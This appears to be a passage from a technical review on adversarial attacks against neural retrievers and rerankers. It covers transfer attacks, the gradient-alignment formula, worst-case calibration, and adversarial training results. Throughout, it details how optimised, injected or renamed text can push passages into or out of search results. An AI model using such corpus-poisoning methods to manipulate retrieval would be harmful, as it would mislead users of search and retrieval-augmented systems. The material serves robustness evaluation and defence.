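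Li, Cao and colleagues reversed their attack to try to promote a document. They picked a random document from the economics collection, treated it as the correct answer to every query, and optimised the added tokens to increase similarity. The share of queries with the document in the top 50 rose from about 0.2% to 0.6%. Promoting this document was much harder than hiding one, because it was unrelated to most of the queries, whereas a relevant document near the cutoff had to fall only a few places in the hiding experiment.

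The comparison attack suggests that promotion can transfer just as well. Although the language model was instructed to lower the document's rank, its tokens raised the share of relevant documents in the top 50 on all seven retrievers. Li, Cao and colleagues suspect that language models tend to write related text even when the task calls for unrelated text. On four of the retrievers, this accidental promotion was larger than the demotion from the optimised tokens, though the language model had the advantage of seeing the real query.

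Transfer may therefore depend more on whether the text relies on something many models share than on whether the attacker wants to raise or lower a document's rank. Words related to the query raise a document on most retrievers, and unrelated words lower it. A string that depends on one model's peculiarities will probably transfer badly for either goal. A fair test would use the same documents, surrogate and number of tokens for both goals, and compare the average change in similarity on the target model, with random words and query words as controls.

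### Why the results differ so much

The table sets out the main differences between the studies. Their success measures differ too, so the last column doesn't give a ranking.

| Study | Goal and text | Queries | Source and target | Result on the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Promote a real document with synonyms | One known query | Surrogate trained on the target's rankings | 60.5% to 69.9% reach the shortlist |
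| Chang and colleagues | Promote an instruction with ten free tokens | One known query | Ready-made models, some from one family | 10% to an average of 74% in the top five |
| Gupta | Promote nonsense without query words | One known query | Three separately trained encoders | 0% to 35.2% beat the best judged passage |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Promote gibberish | All queries | Seven encoders | Mostly 0.0% in the top 20 |
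| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Promote gibberish | All queries | Eight encoders and large models | Below 1% in the top 20 |
| Li, Cao and colleagues | Hide a real document with ten tokens | Unknown queries that the document answers | A language model and seven retrievers | 1% to 15% fewer relevant documents in the top 50 |

The query setting probably explains part of the difference. A passage optimised for one query can be very similar to it, so it can lose some of that similarity on another model and still rank well. In the all-queries setting, each passage has to match a group of queries, so it is usually less similar to any one of them and has less similarity to lose. This can't fully explain the failures, because 50 passages optimised on BGE-M3 reached that model's top 20 for 55.0% of HotpotQA queries and still almost never worked on other models.

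How well an attack transfers depends on its text, even when the query setting is the same. Gupta, like Chang and colleagues, targeted known queries on FiQA, but Gupta's strings succeeded on other models for at most 4.3% of queries. Readable text might transfer better than gibberish because different models learn similar meanings for ordinary words. But readability alone may not be enough. PRADA's synonyms kept documents fairly readable, and many still lost their positions when the retriever ranked them instead of the reranker.

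Attacks sometimes transfer better between related models, but not always. Chang and colleagues' prefixes transferred well within the Qwen family, and the hiding attack worked best on the larger model from the surrogate's family. But in the 2026 study by Li and colleagues, transfer stayed below 1% between Qwen3-Embedding-8B and ReasonEmbed, two retrievers built on Qwen3 models of the same size. These two had different retrieval training, whereas the open Qwen3 models that Chang and colleagues used differ mainly in size. The studies also used different query settings, so they don't show which kind of similarity between models matters.

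Nobody has yet thoroughly tested imitation on retrievers built on large language models. Li and colleagues left it out because a poor surrogate would make the target look safer than it is, and training good ones for several large models takes a lot of compute. Li, Cao and colleagues included a version of PRADA that could query the target and fine-tune a surrogate, Qwen1.5-4B, on 10% of the queries and documents. It lowered the share of relevant documents in Qwen1.5-7B's top 50 from 44.2% to 42.5%. GCG lowered it to 42.4% using the same surrogate without fine-tuning, so the imitation may have been too poor to help.

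## When does a transfer result estimate the worst case?

A transfer attack's success rate is a lower bound on a retriever's worst-case vulnerability, which may be much higher. To estimate the worst case from this rate, the evaluator also needs to know how much of an attack's success usually carries over to another model. This depends largely on how similarly the two models react to the same edits. In published tests, the share that carries over ranges from almost none to all.

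### Transfer cannot exceed the worst case

Worst-case vulnerability V is the highest success rate that any permitted set of passages can achieve. A set optimised on another model is permitted if it keeps to the same budget and rules, so the success rate of a transfer attack can't exceed V.

A transfer attack's success rate can exceed that of a particular white-box attack, because the white-box search may have missed passages that the transfer attack found. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers by planting bad examples in the training data, and found that examples optimised on a surrogate sometimes did more damage than examples optimised on the target itself. They attribute this to smoother surrogates, on which a search is less likely to get stuck at a poor solution.

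A transfer ratio above 1 therefore shows that the white-box attack was too weak. The evaluator should report the higher of the two rates as the lower bound on V. The evaluator can also restart the white-box search from the transferred passages. A search that accepts only swaps that raise the target's score can't end with a lower score than it started with.

### How gradient alignment limits transfer

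Demontis and colleagues also derive how much of an attack's effect should transfer to the target. They work with a classifier's loss, but the same steps apply to a retriever's similarity score. Let g be the gradient of the target's score with respect to the input, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's score. A small edit δ raises the target's score by about δ · g. Suppose the attacker may move the input a distance of at most ε.

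A white-box attacker moves in the direction of g and gains

ε g · g / ‖g‖ = ε ‖g‖

A transfer attacker moves in the direction of ĝ instead. On the target, this gains

ε ĝ · g / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos(ĝ, g)

The transferred gain is the white-box gain multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients point the same way, the two gains are equal. If they are at right angles, the edit doesn't change the target's score, and if the cosine is negative, the edit lowers it.

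A weak transfer result can therefore have two causes. The target's gradient may be small, which makes the model resistant to small edits from any attacker. Or the surrogate's gradient may be poorly aligned with the target's, in which case the attacker only chose a bad surrogate. The transfer result is a product of the two factors, so it can't show which one was small.

To test the formula, Demontis and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten eights from nines. Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients had higher ratios of transfer error to white-box error, and the correlation was statistically significant. The main findings also held for detectors of malicious Android apps, where the attacker could only switch on up to 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features. Switching features on resembles swapping tokens more than changing pixel brightness does.

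### Why success rates can fall faster than alignment

Suppose a draft passage scores 0.15 below the tenth-best passage for a query. A white-box attack adds 0.30, which puts the passage in the top ten with 0.15 to spare. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the target's, the transfer attack adds a fifth as much, 0.06, and leaves the passage 0.09 short of the top ten. The transfer attack would need a cosine of at least 0.5 to succeed.

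Over many queries, the loss depends on the gain each query needs. Suppose ten queries need gains of 0.09, 0.11, 0.13 and so on up to 0.27, and the white-box attack still adds 0.30 to each.

| Cosine between gradients | Transferred gain | Queries won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 8 of 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |

The opposite happens when the competition is weak. If every query needed a gain of only 0.05, a cosine of 0.2 would be enough to succeed on all ten. The transfer ratio therefore depends on the collection as well as the two models, so evaluators should record the average gain in similarity alongside the success rate.

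*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) shows the effect of competition on real models. Wang, Huang and colleagues attack retrievers that match a programmer's question to a piece of code. They rename the variables and functions in an irrelevant snippet, which changes its vector but not what the code does. They optimised snippets on CodeT5+ (110 million parameters) and tested them on OASIS (1.5 billion), Nomic-embed-code (7 billion) and the proprietary Voyage-code-3.

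For each question, a tenth of the irrelevant snippets were replaced with attacked ones. The table compares the average transferred gain with the usual gap in similarity between correct and irrelevant code. It also shows the net percentage of first-ranked correct snippets that lost that position. CosQA contains Python code and CLARC contains C++.

| Target | CosQA: gap closed | CosQA: first places lost | CLARC: gap closed | CLARC: first places lost |
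| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASIS | 85% | 96% | 42% | 32% |
| Nomic-embed-code | 99% | 96% | 51% | 43% |
| Voyage-code-3 | 81% | 94% | 41% | 40% |

Against OASIS, the attack closed half as much of the gap on CLARC as on CosQA, but it took only a third as many first places. Success rates on CosQA were so high that they hide most of the difference between the targets, partly because the attacker had about 50 snippets aimed at each question and needed only one to rank first.

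### Where token swaps strain the formula

The formula assumes that both models receive the same input and that the edit is small. Neither assumption fits text well. Each retriever has its own vocabulary (about 32,000 tokens for CodeT5+ and about 152,000 for OASIS) and its own token embeddings, often of different dimensions, so the cosine between two retrievers' gradients may be undefined. Swapping a token is also a large edit, over which the gradient may change completely.

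An evaluator can avoid both problems by making a few thousand word swaps in a set of texts, recording exactly how much each swap changes each model's score, and computing the correlation r between the two lists of changes. If the changes on both models follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread, a swap that adds 0.10 to the surrogate's score will add r × 0.10 to the target's score on average. This is the same rule as before, with r in place of the cosine.

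The correlation measured on ordinary text will probably still overstate how well a long attack transfers. At every step, the search picks the swap that the surrogate scores highest, even if it scores well only because of that model's quirks. After thousands of steps, the text may consist mostly of such swaps. Zhong and colleagues' HotFlip attack takes up to 5,000 steps and almost never transfers, whereas the code attack runs for only five rounds. The two attacks differ in many other ways, so the number of steps is at most part of the explanation. To test whether long searches hurt transfer, one could save the passage at several points during one attack and try each version on other models.

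### How predictable was transfer in the code study?

Wang and colleagues also measured how well an attack's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the target. They attacked 10,000 pairs of questions and irrelevant snippets from each dataset. The table gives the average gain in cosine similarity and the correlation between the gains on the two models.

| Optimised on → tested on | CosQA: gain | CosQA: correlation | CLARC: gain | CLARC: correlation |
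| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeT5+ → CodeT5+ | 0.389 | – | 0.266 | – |
| CodeT5+ → OASIS | 0.182 | 0.63 | 0.131 | 0.61 |
| CodeT5+ → Nomic-embed-code | 0.393 | 0.62 | 0.247 | 0.63 |
| CodeT5+ → Voyage-code-3 | 0.271 | 0.64 | 0.140 | 0.58 |
| OASIS → OASIS | 0.137 | – | 0.092 | – |
| OASIS → CodeT5+ | 0.232 | 0.76 | 0.128 | 0.69 |
| OASIS → Nomic-embed-code | 0.284 | 0.85 | 0.158 | 0.87 |
| OASIS → Voyage-code-3 | 0.190 | 0.88 | 0.088 | 0.86 |

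When an attack raised a snippet's similarity on the surrogate, it also raised it on the target in 95.7% to 99.99% of cases. The size of the gain was less predictable than its direction. With a correlation of 0.63, the gain on CodeT5+ accounts for about 40% of the variation in the gain on the target (0.63² ≈ 0.40). For attacks from OASIS to Voyage-code-3 on CosQA, the share is about 78%.

These correlations help an attacker decide which snippets to plant, but they don't show how close transfer comes to the worst case. If every snippet gained a tenth as much on the target as on the surrogate, the correlation would still be 1. Gains on OASIS predicted the targets' gains better than gains on CodeT5+ did, but attacks built on OASIS were weaker on both targets the two surrogates shared.

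The attack probably transfers well because, when it chooses a new name, it adds a bonus for tokens similar to those in the question. Without this bonus, the CosQA gain fell by 20% on CodeT5+, where the attack was optimised, and by 42% on Nomic-embed-code. When the attack instead used only similarity to the question, without gradients, the gain on Nomic-embed-code fell by only 10%. Wang and colleagues say the cause of transfer remains unclear and suggest that the models may share pretraining data. The two explanations are compatible, because models trained on similar code may learn the same associations between words.

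The attack also still worked when both the model and the wording of the questions changed. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini paraphrase each CosQA question, then tested the same snippets on the paraphrases. The snippets kept 86% to 94% of their gains.

### Calibrating with the transfer ratio

An evaluator who can't run a white-box attack on a closed model could estimate the attack's success rate from similar open models. They would run both white-box and transfer attacks on the open models, compute the transfer ratio (transfer success rate divided by white-box success rate), and divide the closed model's transfer success rate by that ratio. If the ratio is 0.5 and the transfer attack succeeds on the closed model for 20% of queries, the estimated white-box success rate is 40%.

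The code study provides enough data to test this method on average gains, for example by estimating the white-box gain on Voyage-code-3 for CosQA. With CodeT5+ as the surrogate and OASIS as the calibration model, the ratio is 0.182 / 0.137 ≈ 1.33. Dividing the transfer gain of 0.271 on Voyage-code-3 by this ratio gives an estimate of 0.20. With OASIS as the surrogate and CodeT5+ as the calibration model, the ratio is 0.232 / 0.389 ≈ 0.60, and the estimate is 0.32. The first estimate is too low to be the worst case, because the transferred snippets already gained 0.271. The second is possible, but a single calibration model is a weak basis for it.

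The ratios of 1.33 and 0.60 also conflict with the first-order formula. They should have been equal and at most 1, because the cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions and never exceeds 1. The most likely reason is that the white-box attack on OASIS was weak. It chooses new names by their estimated effect and computes an exact score only for the finished snippet in each round, much like the bare form of HotFlip that performed badly in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests. A weak white-box attack makes the calibration ratio too high, which leads to an underestimate of the worst case.

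Calibration fails when almost nothing transfers. If a transfer attack succeeds on a closed model for 0.5% of queries, a ratio of 0.1 would imply a white-box rate of 5%, and a ratio of 0.01 would imply 50%. Li and colleagues found transfer rates below 1% for every pair of models in the all-queries setting, so small errors in those rates would change the estimate enormously. The ratio is undefined for GTE because the white-box attack never succeeded on it either.

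### What makes a surrogate useful

Two models built on the same base often react similarly to edits. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their GASLITE passages, unchanged, on all the other retrievers in their study. Transfer was limited overall, but it occurred between Contriever and Contriever-MS, between aMPNet and mMPNet, and between E5 and Arctic, which its developers trained on top of E5. Transfer was stronger when the attack targeted one concept than when it targeted all queries.

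A shared base model is neither necessary nor sufficient for attacks to transfer well. Attacks transferred very well from CodeT5+ to Nomic-embed-code, although the second model is about 64 times larger and splits text differently. But the 2025 reproduction of HotFlip found very little transfer between Contriever and Contriever-MS, which share a base, in the all-queries setting.

High retrieval accuracy isn't a reliable sign of a good surrogate. CodeT5+ produced stronger attacks on Voyage-code-3 than OASIS did, even though OASIS uses the same tokeniser as Voyage-code-3 and is better at code search, with a mean reciprocal rank of 80.6 on CosQA against 74.1 for CodeT5+. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that simpler, more strongly regularised models made better surrogates for attacks on inputs, because their gradients were more stable and, on average, better aligned with the targets'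 gradients. In that study, surrogates also worked about as well when trained on only 20% of the available data.

Results on a surrogate may also fail to reveal which features of the text matter to the target. Wang and colleagues normally make new names follow the original naming style, such as words joined by underscores. Dropping this rule made almost no difference on the embedding models. They then asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro to pick the function that matched a question from a set of code snippets, two of which had been attacked. The normal attack reduced accuracy from 92–99% to 70–83%, but without the style rule it reduced accuracy only to 87–95%. Testing the two versions on CodeT5+ alone would not have revealed this difference.

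### Several surrogates, one budget

Using several surrogates makes a misleading failure less likely. Suppose three surrogates each produce a passage that succeeds on 20% of known queries. If the passages succeed independently, at least one of the three works for 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of queries. If they all succeed on the same queries, the figure stays at 20%, and if their successes never overlap, it reaches 60%.

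For known queries, taking the best result per query gives a lower bound on V, even with a budget of one passage per query. V is defined for an attacker who plants the best permitted passage, and the evaluator has found one that works. A real attacker without access to the target wouldn't know which of the three to plant, so the combined rate overstates what that attacker would achieve with one passage.

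In the all-queries setting, the same passages have to serve every query, so the evaluator can't pick a different surrogate's passages for each test query without exceeding the budget. They should choose one set of passages using the sample queries, then score it on new queries.

The ratio should also come from the same budget as the result it corrects. Wang and colleagues tested an attack on 20 questions with a shared collection of 500 snippets. With 20 attacked snippets, one per question, the mean reciprocal rank fell by 38.2 points on CodeT5+, the model they had optimised the attack on, but by only 11.9 on OASIS and 14.4 on Nomic-embed-code. With five attacked snippets, each aimed at four questions, the drops were 4.4, 4.3 and 5.8 points, respectively. The transferred attack looks much weaker than the original with 20 snippets, but about equally strong with five. With only 20 questions,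 some of this difference may be due to chance.

### Does transfer at least rank models correctly?

Transfer results may not measure the worst case, and they can also fail to show which of two models is more vulnerable. In Li and colleagues' experiments, white-box attacks nearly always succeeded on Contriever and never on GTE, but transfer attacks almost never worked on either. Someone choosing a retriever from the transfer results alone would have no reason to prefer GTE.

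The first-order formula explains how such a large difference can disappear. Contriever is very sensitive to some edits, so its gradient is large, but multiplying it by a cosine near zero gives a value near zero. Transfer ranks models correctly only if the surrogate is about equally aligned with each of them, or if the differences in vulnerability are large enough to outweigh the differences in alignment.

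Transfer attacks can even reverse the order in which models rank by vulnerability, as Contriever's resistance to transferred text in the known-query studies suggests. In the code study, the white-box gain on CLARC was 0.266 on CodeT5+ and 0.092 on OASIS. With snippets made on the other model, the gains were 0.128 and 0.131.

Transfer results are more useful for comparing attackers. If passages made on one surrogate succeed against a target for 60% of queries, and passages made on another succeed for 5%, an attacker with the first surrogate is more dangerous to that target. The target is the same in both cases, so its sensitivity is held constant.

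### Stored attacks on a fine-tuned model

Transfer results are especially misleading when the target has already learned to resist the kind of attack being transferred. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one version of CodeT5+ only on attack examples, in which the model had to score the correct code above snippets altered to match the question. They fine-tuned another on a mix of these examples and ordinary training data from CosQA.

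They then tested both versions with stored attacks, optimised earlier on the original CodeT5+ or on OASIS, and with new white-box attacks on the fine-tuned weights. For the original model, the stored CodeT5+ attack is also the white-box attack. The last three columns give the average gain in similarity.

| Version of CodeT5+ | Mean reciprocal rank | Stored attack from CodeT5+ | Stored attack from OASIS | Fresh white-box attack |
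| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 72.4 | 0.399 | 0.223 | 0.399 |
| Attack examples only | 34.1 | −0.227 | −0.157 | 0.071 |
| Mixed data | 72.3 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.347 |

Mixed training removed 90% of the vulnerability as measured by the stored attacks from CodeT5+, but only 13% as measured by the fresh attack. It did so without reducing search quality. The model had learned to recognise the old attacks, but an attacker with the new weights could find others that worked nearly as well. Training on attack examples alone remained effective against the fresh attack, but it ruined the model as a search tool.

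Calibration would not have corrected this underestimate. On the original model, attacks from OASIS gained 56% as much as the white-box attack. Applying this ratio to the mixed version gives an estimated white-box gain of 0.044 / 0.56 ≈ 0.08, less than a quarter of the true gain of 0.347. A ratio from undefended models is therefore unreliable for a target whose developers may have trained it against attacks, and outsiders often can't tell whether a commercial provider has done so.

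The fresh attacks on the mixed version also worked on other models. They gained 0.155 on OASIS, 0.299 on Nomic-embed-code and 0.226 on Voyage-code-3, compared with 0.182, 0.393 and 0.271 for attacks made on the original CodeT5+. This fine-tuned model resisted attacks made on OASIS, but attacks made on it still worked on OASIS, so low transfer into a model doesn't mean that its weaknesses are unique to it.

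### Open-weight models and private fine-tunes

When a retriever runs an unmodified open-weight model, an attacker who identifies the exact version has white-box access. The transfer rate then applies only to attackers who misidentify the model.

Similarity scores can help an attacker identify which model a system uses, because different models produce scores in different ranges. In the code study, the average similarity between a CosQA question and an irrelevant snippet was 0.02 on Nomic-embed-code, 0.21 on CodeT5+, 0.38 on Voyage-code-3 and 0.47 on OASIS. An attacker who sees a system's scores for a few known texts could compare them with the scores each candidate model gives the same texts. An attacker who sees only ranked lists would have to compare the order of the results, which requires knowing at least some of the documents in the collection.

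When a target model has been privately fine-tuned, an attacker who knows only the base model no longer has an exact match for it. This attacker has more information than one who knows nothing about the model, but less than one who has the fine-tuned weights. Their best attack can't exceed the worst case for the fine-tuned model, and how close it comes depends on the fine-tuning and the attack.

Existing results are mixed, as with GASLITE and HotFlip on the two Contriever models. In the code study, attacks made on the original CodeT5+ kept a tenth of their gain on the version fine-tuned with mixed data. The figure would probably be higher for ordinary private fine-tuning, because the training in this study included examples of the same attack. Fine-tuning only on a company's own documents does not specifically train a model to resist text optimised on the base model.

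The operator of a private fine-tune can measure this directly, since they have both sets of weights:

1. Run a white-box attack on the fine-tuned model to get the best available lower bound on its worst case.
2. Run the same attack, with the same budget, on the public base model, and plant the resulting passages in front of the fine-tuned one.
3. Start a new white-box attack from the transferred passages, in case the first one got stuck.

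The second result shows what an attacker who knows only the base model could do today. The first and third show what one could do if the weights leaked. A large gap between the second result and the other two means the system's safety depends on keeping the weights secret, so the operator should protect them.

Keeping a model's weights secret protects it much less when outsiders can query it. Prefixes that Chang and colleagues transferred from the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model worked on OpenAI's model for 10% of queries, compared with 80% for prefixes optimised using vectors from OpenAI's service. A transfer test using only that surrogate would have missed most of the successful attacks available to a paying customer.

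## Does adversarial training make retrievers robust?

Adversarial training trains a model on attacked texts so that it learns not to score them too high. In a broad comparison from February 2026, this made some attacks much less successful and others slower, but an attacker with enough computing time could still push most irrelevant passages to first place. How well the training works depends mainly on whether the attacker uses the kind of edit the model was trained on, and on how many edits the attacker can make.

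### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attack:

min_θ E [ max_{p′ ∈ B(p)} L(θ; q, p′) ]

E is the average over training queries q and passages p, B(p) is the set of texts the attacker may turn p into, and L is high when the model misranks the passages for q. The inner maximum represents the attacker's best edit, and the outer minimum represents the developer's response.

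Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, for the same reason that nobody can compute a retriever's worst-case vulnerability. The developer has to approximate the maximum again for every batch of training examples, because the weights keep changing. Most methods therefore use an attack that needs very little compute, often a single edit. The loss under this attack is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a model with a low training loss may still fail against a longer search.

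### How each method changes the loss

Tamber and colleagues compare five methods, all of which add a term to the usual contrastive loss. For a query whose relevant passage scores s⁺ and whose seven irrelevant passages each have a score s⁻, this loss is

L = −log( e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) )

The temperature τ sets how much small differences in score matter. For the retriever it is 0.01, so a passage that scores 0.05 higher than another gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much weight.

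Gradient methods perturb the token embeddings instead of the text, which avoids a search over words. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from image classification, computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the embeddings. It then moves every entry by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(g)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually takes several smaller steps, and pulls the perturbation back whenever it leaves a ball of radius ε. Researchers had trained retrievers with FGSM by 2023, but mainly to improve search quality. This training improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar collections, and on queries with typing errors.

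Tamber and colleagues' version of PGD starts from a random point in the ball and takes a single step. The model then trains on L(e) + L(e + δ), the loss on the clean embeddings e plus the loss on the perturbed ones. Their medium setting for the retriever is ε = 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004. Replacing one token with another usually moves an embedding much further than this, so PGD covers small movements in any direction but not the larger ones a text attacker makes.

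HotFlip training uses real tokens. It makes one gradient-guided swap in each passage and adds a penalty if the score rises:

w · max(0, s(q, p′) − s(q, p))²

Here p is the clean passage, p′ is the edited one and w is a weight. Suppose the clean passage scores 0.70. If the edited version scores 0.68, there is no penalty. If it scores 0.74, the squared difference is 0.0016, and multiplying by the retriever's medium weight of 512 gives a penalty of 0.82, about as large as the contrastive loss.

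The same penalty works for simple edits, which insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words. It also works for sentence injection, which adds an unrelated sentence to a passage. For query injection, Tamber and colleagues copy the query into an irrelevant passage n and penalise the model only if the result n′ outscores the relevant passage p⁺:

w · max(0, s(q, n′) − s(q, p⁺))²

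In paraphrase matching, a language model rewrites each passage, and the penalty is the squared difference between the original's score and the rewrite's. This penalty therefore discourages drops in score as well as rises.

The combined method applies PGD to every token and makes one other change to each passage, chosen at random from simple edits, HotFlip swaps and injections. It leaves out paraphrasing, which barely improved robustness. Training took about 20 hours on one H100 GPU for the retriever and 40 hours on four for the reranker.

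A developer can also run a full attack in advance and add the resulting passages to the contrastive loss as irrelevant examples. Li and colleagues tried this on the retriever SimLM with 7,000 passages from their continuous-space attack. The attack's success rate at reaching first place fell by a relative average of 7.9%, which would lower a 50% success rate to about 46%.

*RAGuard* (2026) reports even less benefit on a collection from outside the training data. When 30% of the medical collection NFCorpus was poisoned, the attack success rate was 0.8% without adversarial training and 0.7% with it. But this test has little value because both retrievers were very poor, with a mean reciprocal rank of about 1.5 out of 100, and the attack succeeded too rarely for adversarial training to make much difference.

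### Earlier work on synonym attacks

Before 2026, work on making rankers robust concentrated on synonym attacks such as PRADA. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, split a ranking model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of documents that the model ranks wrongly without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it ranks correctly but that permitted edits could move. Robust error is the sum of the two. If a model ranks 30 of 100 documents wrongly and an attacker can move 25 of the other 70, its robust error is 55%. Ordinary training targets only natural error, so an accurate model can still be easy to attack.

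Liu and colleagues prove that the boundary error is at most the share of documents whose rank some permitted edit would change. Estimating this share requires no human relevance judgements, so developers can train on unlabelled documents too. Their method minimises

λ L_nat + (1 − λ) L_adv

L_nat is a contrastive loss on clean data, L_adv measures how much the ranking changes when an attack replaces words with synonyms, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The proof covers every permitted edit, but training uses only the edits that one attack finds. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model is robust.

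The change in ranking was measured in three ways. The simplest compares the distributions of scores before and after the attack. It can understate the change when one document jumps from last place to first and all the others drop by one, because most of the list keeps its order. The other two compare the order of the whole list, and both worked better.

The table shows the results for a BERT reranker on 1,000 MS MARCO queries, with nine attacked documents per query. The middle columns give the mean reciprocal rank out of 100, and the last column gives the share of attacked documents that rose by at least one place.

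| Training | Clean lists | Attacked lists | Documents raised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 38.3 | 32.3 | 92.1% |
| With random synonyms | 37.1 | 33.2 | 63.2% |
| With attacked documents as examples | 37.4 | 34.5 | 55.1% |
| Perturbation-invariant (ListNet version) | 38.9 | 37.3 | 36.1% |

Training on attacked documents as ordinary examples made the model more robust but slightly worse at search. Perturbation-invariant training improved both robustness and search quality. However, Liu and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same kind of attack, replacing at most 20 words during training, and leave other attacks to future work.

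### Five methods against five attacks

Tamber and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to other attacks. They trained a retriever and a reranker on MS MARCO, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. The retriever started from a version of E5 that had not been trained on labelled search data, and the reranker from Qwen3-0.6B. They then generated new attacks against each trained model. Tests with stored attacks had made a fine-tuned code retriever look far more robust than it was.

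The test uses the 97 queries of TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020. For each query, the attacks edit three passages that human judges had marked irrelevant, trying up to 256 candidate edits at each of up to 512 steps. An attack succeeds if the edited passage ranks first among all 8.8 million passages for the retriever, or among 100 candidate passages for the reranker.

One attack makes simple edits, another makes HotFlip swaps, and a third swaps in words that the language model ModernBERT suggests to fit the context. The third attack can produce fairly readable text. For the query "is caffeine an narcotic", it turned a passage about trees into one in which "rats rapidly begin craving coffee".

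The other two attacks inject content without searching for the best wording. Sentence injection succeeds if it raises the score of a highly relevant passage by any amount, and query injection succeeds if it makes an irrelevant passage rank first.

The next table gives the retriever's results at medium training strength. The first three attack columns show the success rate in per cent, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting each failure as 512 steps. Search quality is the average nDCG@10 over twelve datasets, a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results.

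| Retriever training | HotFlip swaps | Simple edits | Context swaps | Query injection | Sentence injection | Search quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 100 (16.2) | 99.7 (62.7) | 100 (33.9) | 4.3 | 31.2 | 57.0 |
| Simple edits | 100 (20.3) | 94.8 (161) | 100 (38.5) | 3.5 | 29.5 | 57.4 |
| HotFlip | 100 (18.4) | 99.7 (66.4) | 100 (35.2) | 3.7 | 30.2 | 56.8 |
| PGD | 100 (17.4) | 98.6 (80.2) | 100 (36.2) | 4.0 | 28.2 | 58.1 |
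| Injection | 100 (16.0) | 99.3 (63.8) | 100 (33.9) | 1.7 | 10.2 | 57.0 |
| Paraphrase | 100 (16.1) | 99.7 (62.0) | 100 (34.1) | 3.9 | 29.6 | 57.3 |
| Combined | 100 (24.2) | 93.5 (163) | 100 (44.0) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 57.7 |

Combined training cut both kinds of injection by about two-thirds. Every HotFlip attack still succeeded, but the attacks took 24.2 steps on average, up from 16.2.

Training on simple edits helped more against HotFlip than training on HotFlip swaps did. At the strongest settings, the attack took an average of 24.3 steps after either simple-edit training or the combined method, compared with 21.8 after HotFlip training. This may be because BERT often splits a misspelled word into several tokens, so changing one character can alter more of the model's input than swapping a token does.

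The reranker gained more:

| Reranker training | HotFlip swaps | Simple edits | Context swaps | Query injection | Sentence injection | Search quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 97.9 (61.8) | 94.2 (122) | 93.8 (87.6) | 3.08 | 21.1 | 61.5 |
| Simple edits | 95.2 (106) | 75.6 (270) | 90.7 (115) | 3.05 | 23.0 | 62.1 |
| HotFlip | 88.3 (178) | 85.2 (202) | 91.4 (111) | 2.96 | 21.8 | 61.5 |
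| PGD | 97.6 (76.2) | 91.1 (168) | 94.9 (90.9) | 3.29 | 20.1 | 62.2 |
| Injection | 100 (52.4) | 96.2 (112) | 95.9 (82.5) | 0.03 | 0.20 | 61.9 |
| Paraphrase | 98.3 (55.4) | 95.9 (114) | 94.5 (87.5) | 2.57 | 21.1 | 62.3 |
| Combined | 94.5 (151) | 80.8 (273) | 92.4 (116) | 0.03 | 0.32 | 62.4 |

After combined training, HotFlip took more than twice as many steps, and injection almost never worked. The strongest simple-edit training, which the table leaves out, cut the success of simple edits from 94.2% to 30.2%. Context swaps, which don't require the model's weights, still succeeded 88.7% of the time, so testing only simple edits could have made the reranker seem fairly robust.

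Sentence injection counts as a failure if the added sentence lowers the passage's score even slightly, so the low success rates don't show that the models rank altered passages low. A passage may stay near the top after a failed attack, which would satisfy an attacker who wants readers to see an advertisement inside a relevant passage.

These rates are also averages over random sentences, while an attacker can try many and keep the best. If each sentence had an independent 10.4% chance of raising a passage's score on the combined retriever, at least one of ten would do so about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.896¹⁰ ≈ 0.67). The chances aren't independent, because some passages' scores are easier to raise than others, but picking the best of several sentences is never worse for the attacker than using a random one.

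### Why one defence doesn't replace another

Tamber and colleagues trained each model at three strengths and correlated strength with robustness to see which kinds of training help against which attacks. A correlation of 1 means that robustness rose with every increase in strength. The table gives the retriever's correlation first and the reranker's second. The signs in the injection rows are reversed from the original so that a positive number always means stronger training went with greater robustness.

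| Attack | Simple-edit training | HotFlip training | PGD training | Injection training | Paraphrase training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple edits | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.37 / 0.59 | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.07 / −0.20 | 0.17 / −0.18 |
| HotFlip swaps | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.15 / −0.06 | 0.20 / −0.24 |
| Context swaps | 0.68 / 0.53 | 0.39 / 0.27 | 0.47 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.20 / 0.00 |
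| Sentence injection | 0.28 / −0.32 | 0.10 / −0.05 | 0.58 / 0.17 | 0.96 / 0.76 | 0.35 / 0.11 |
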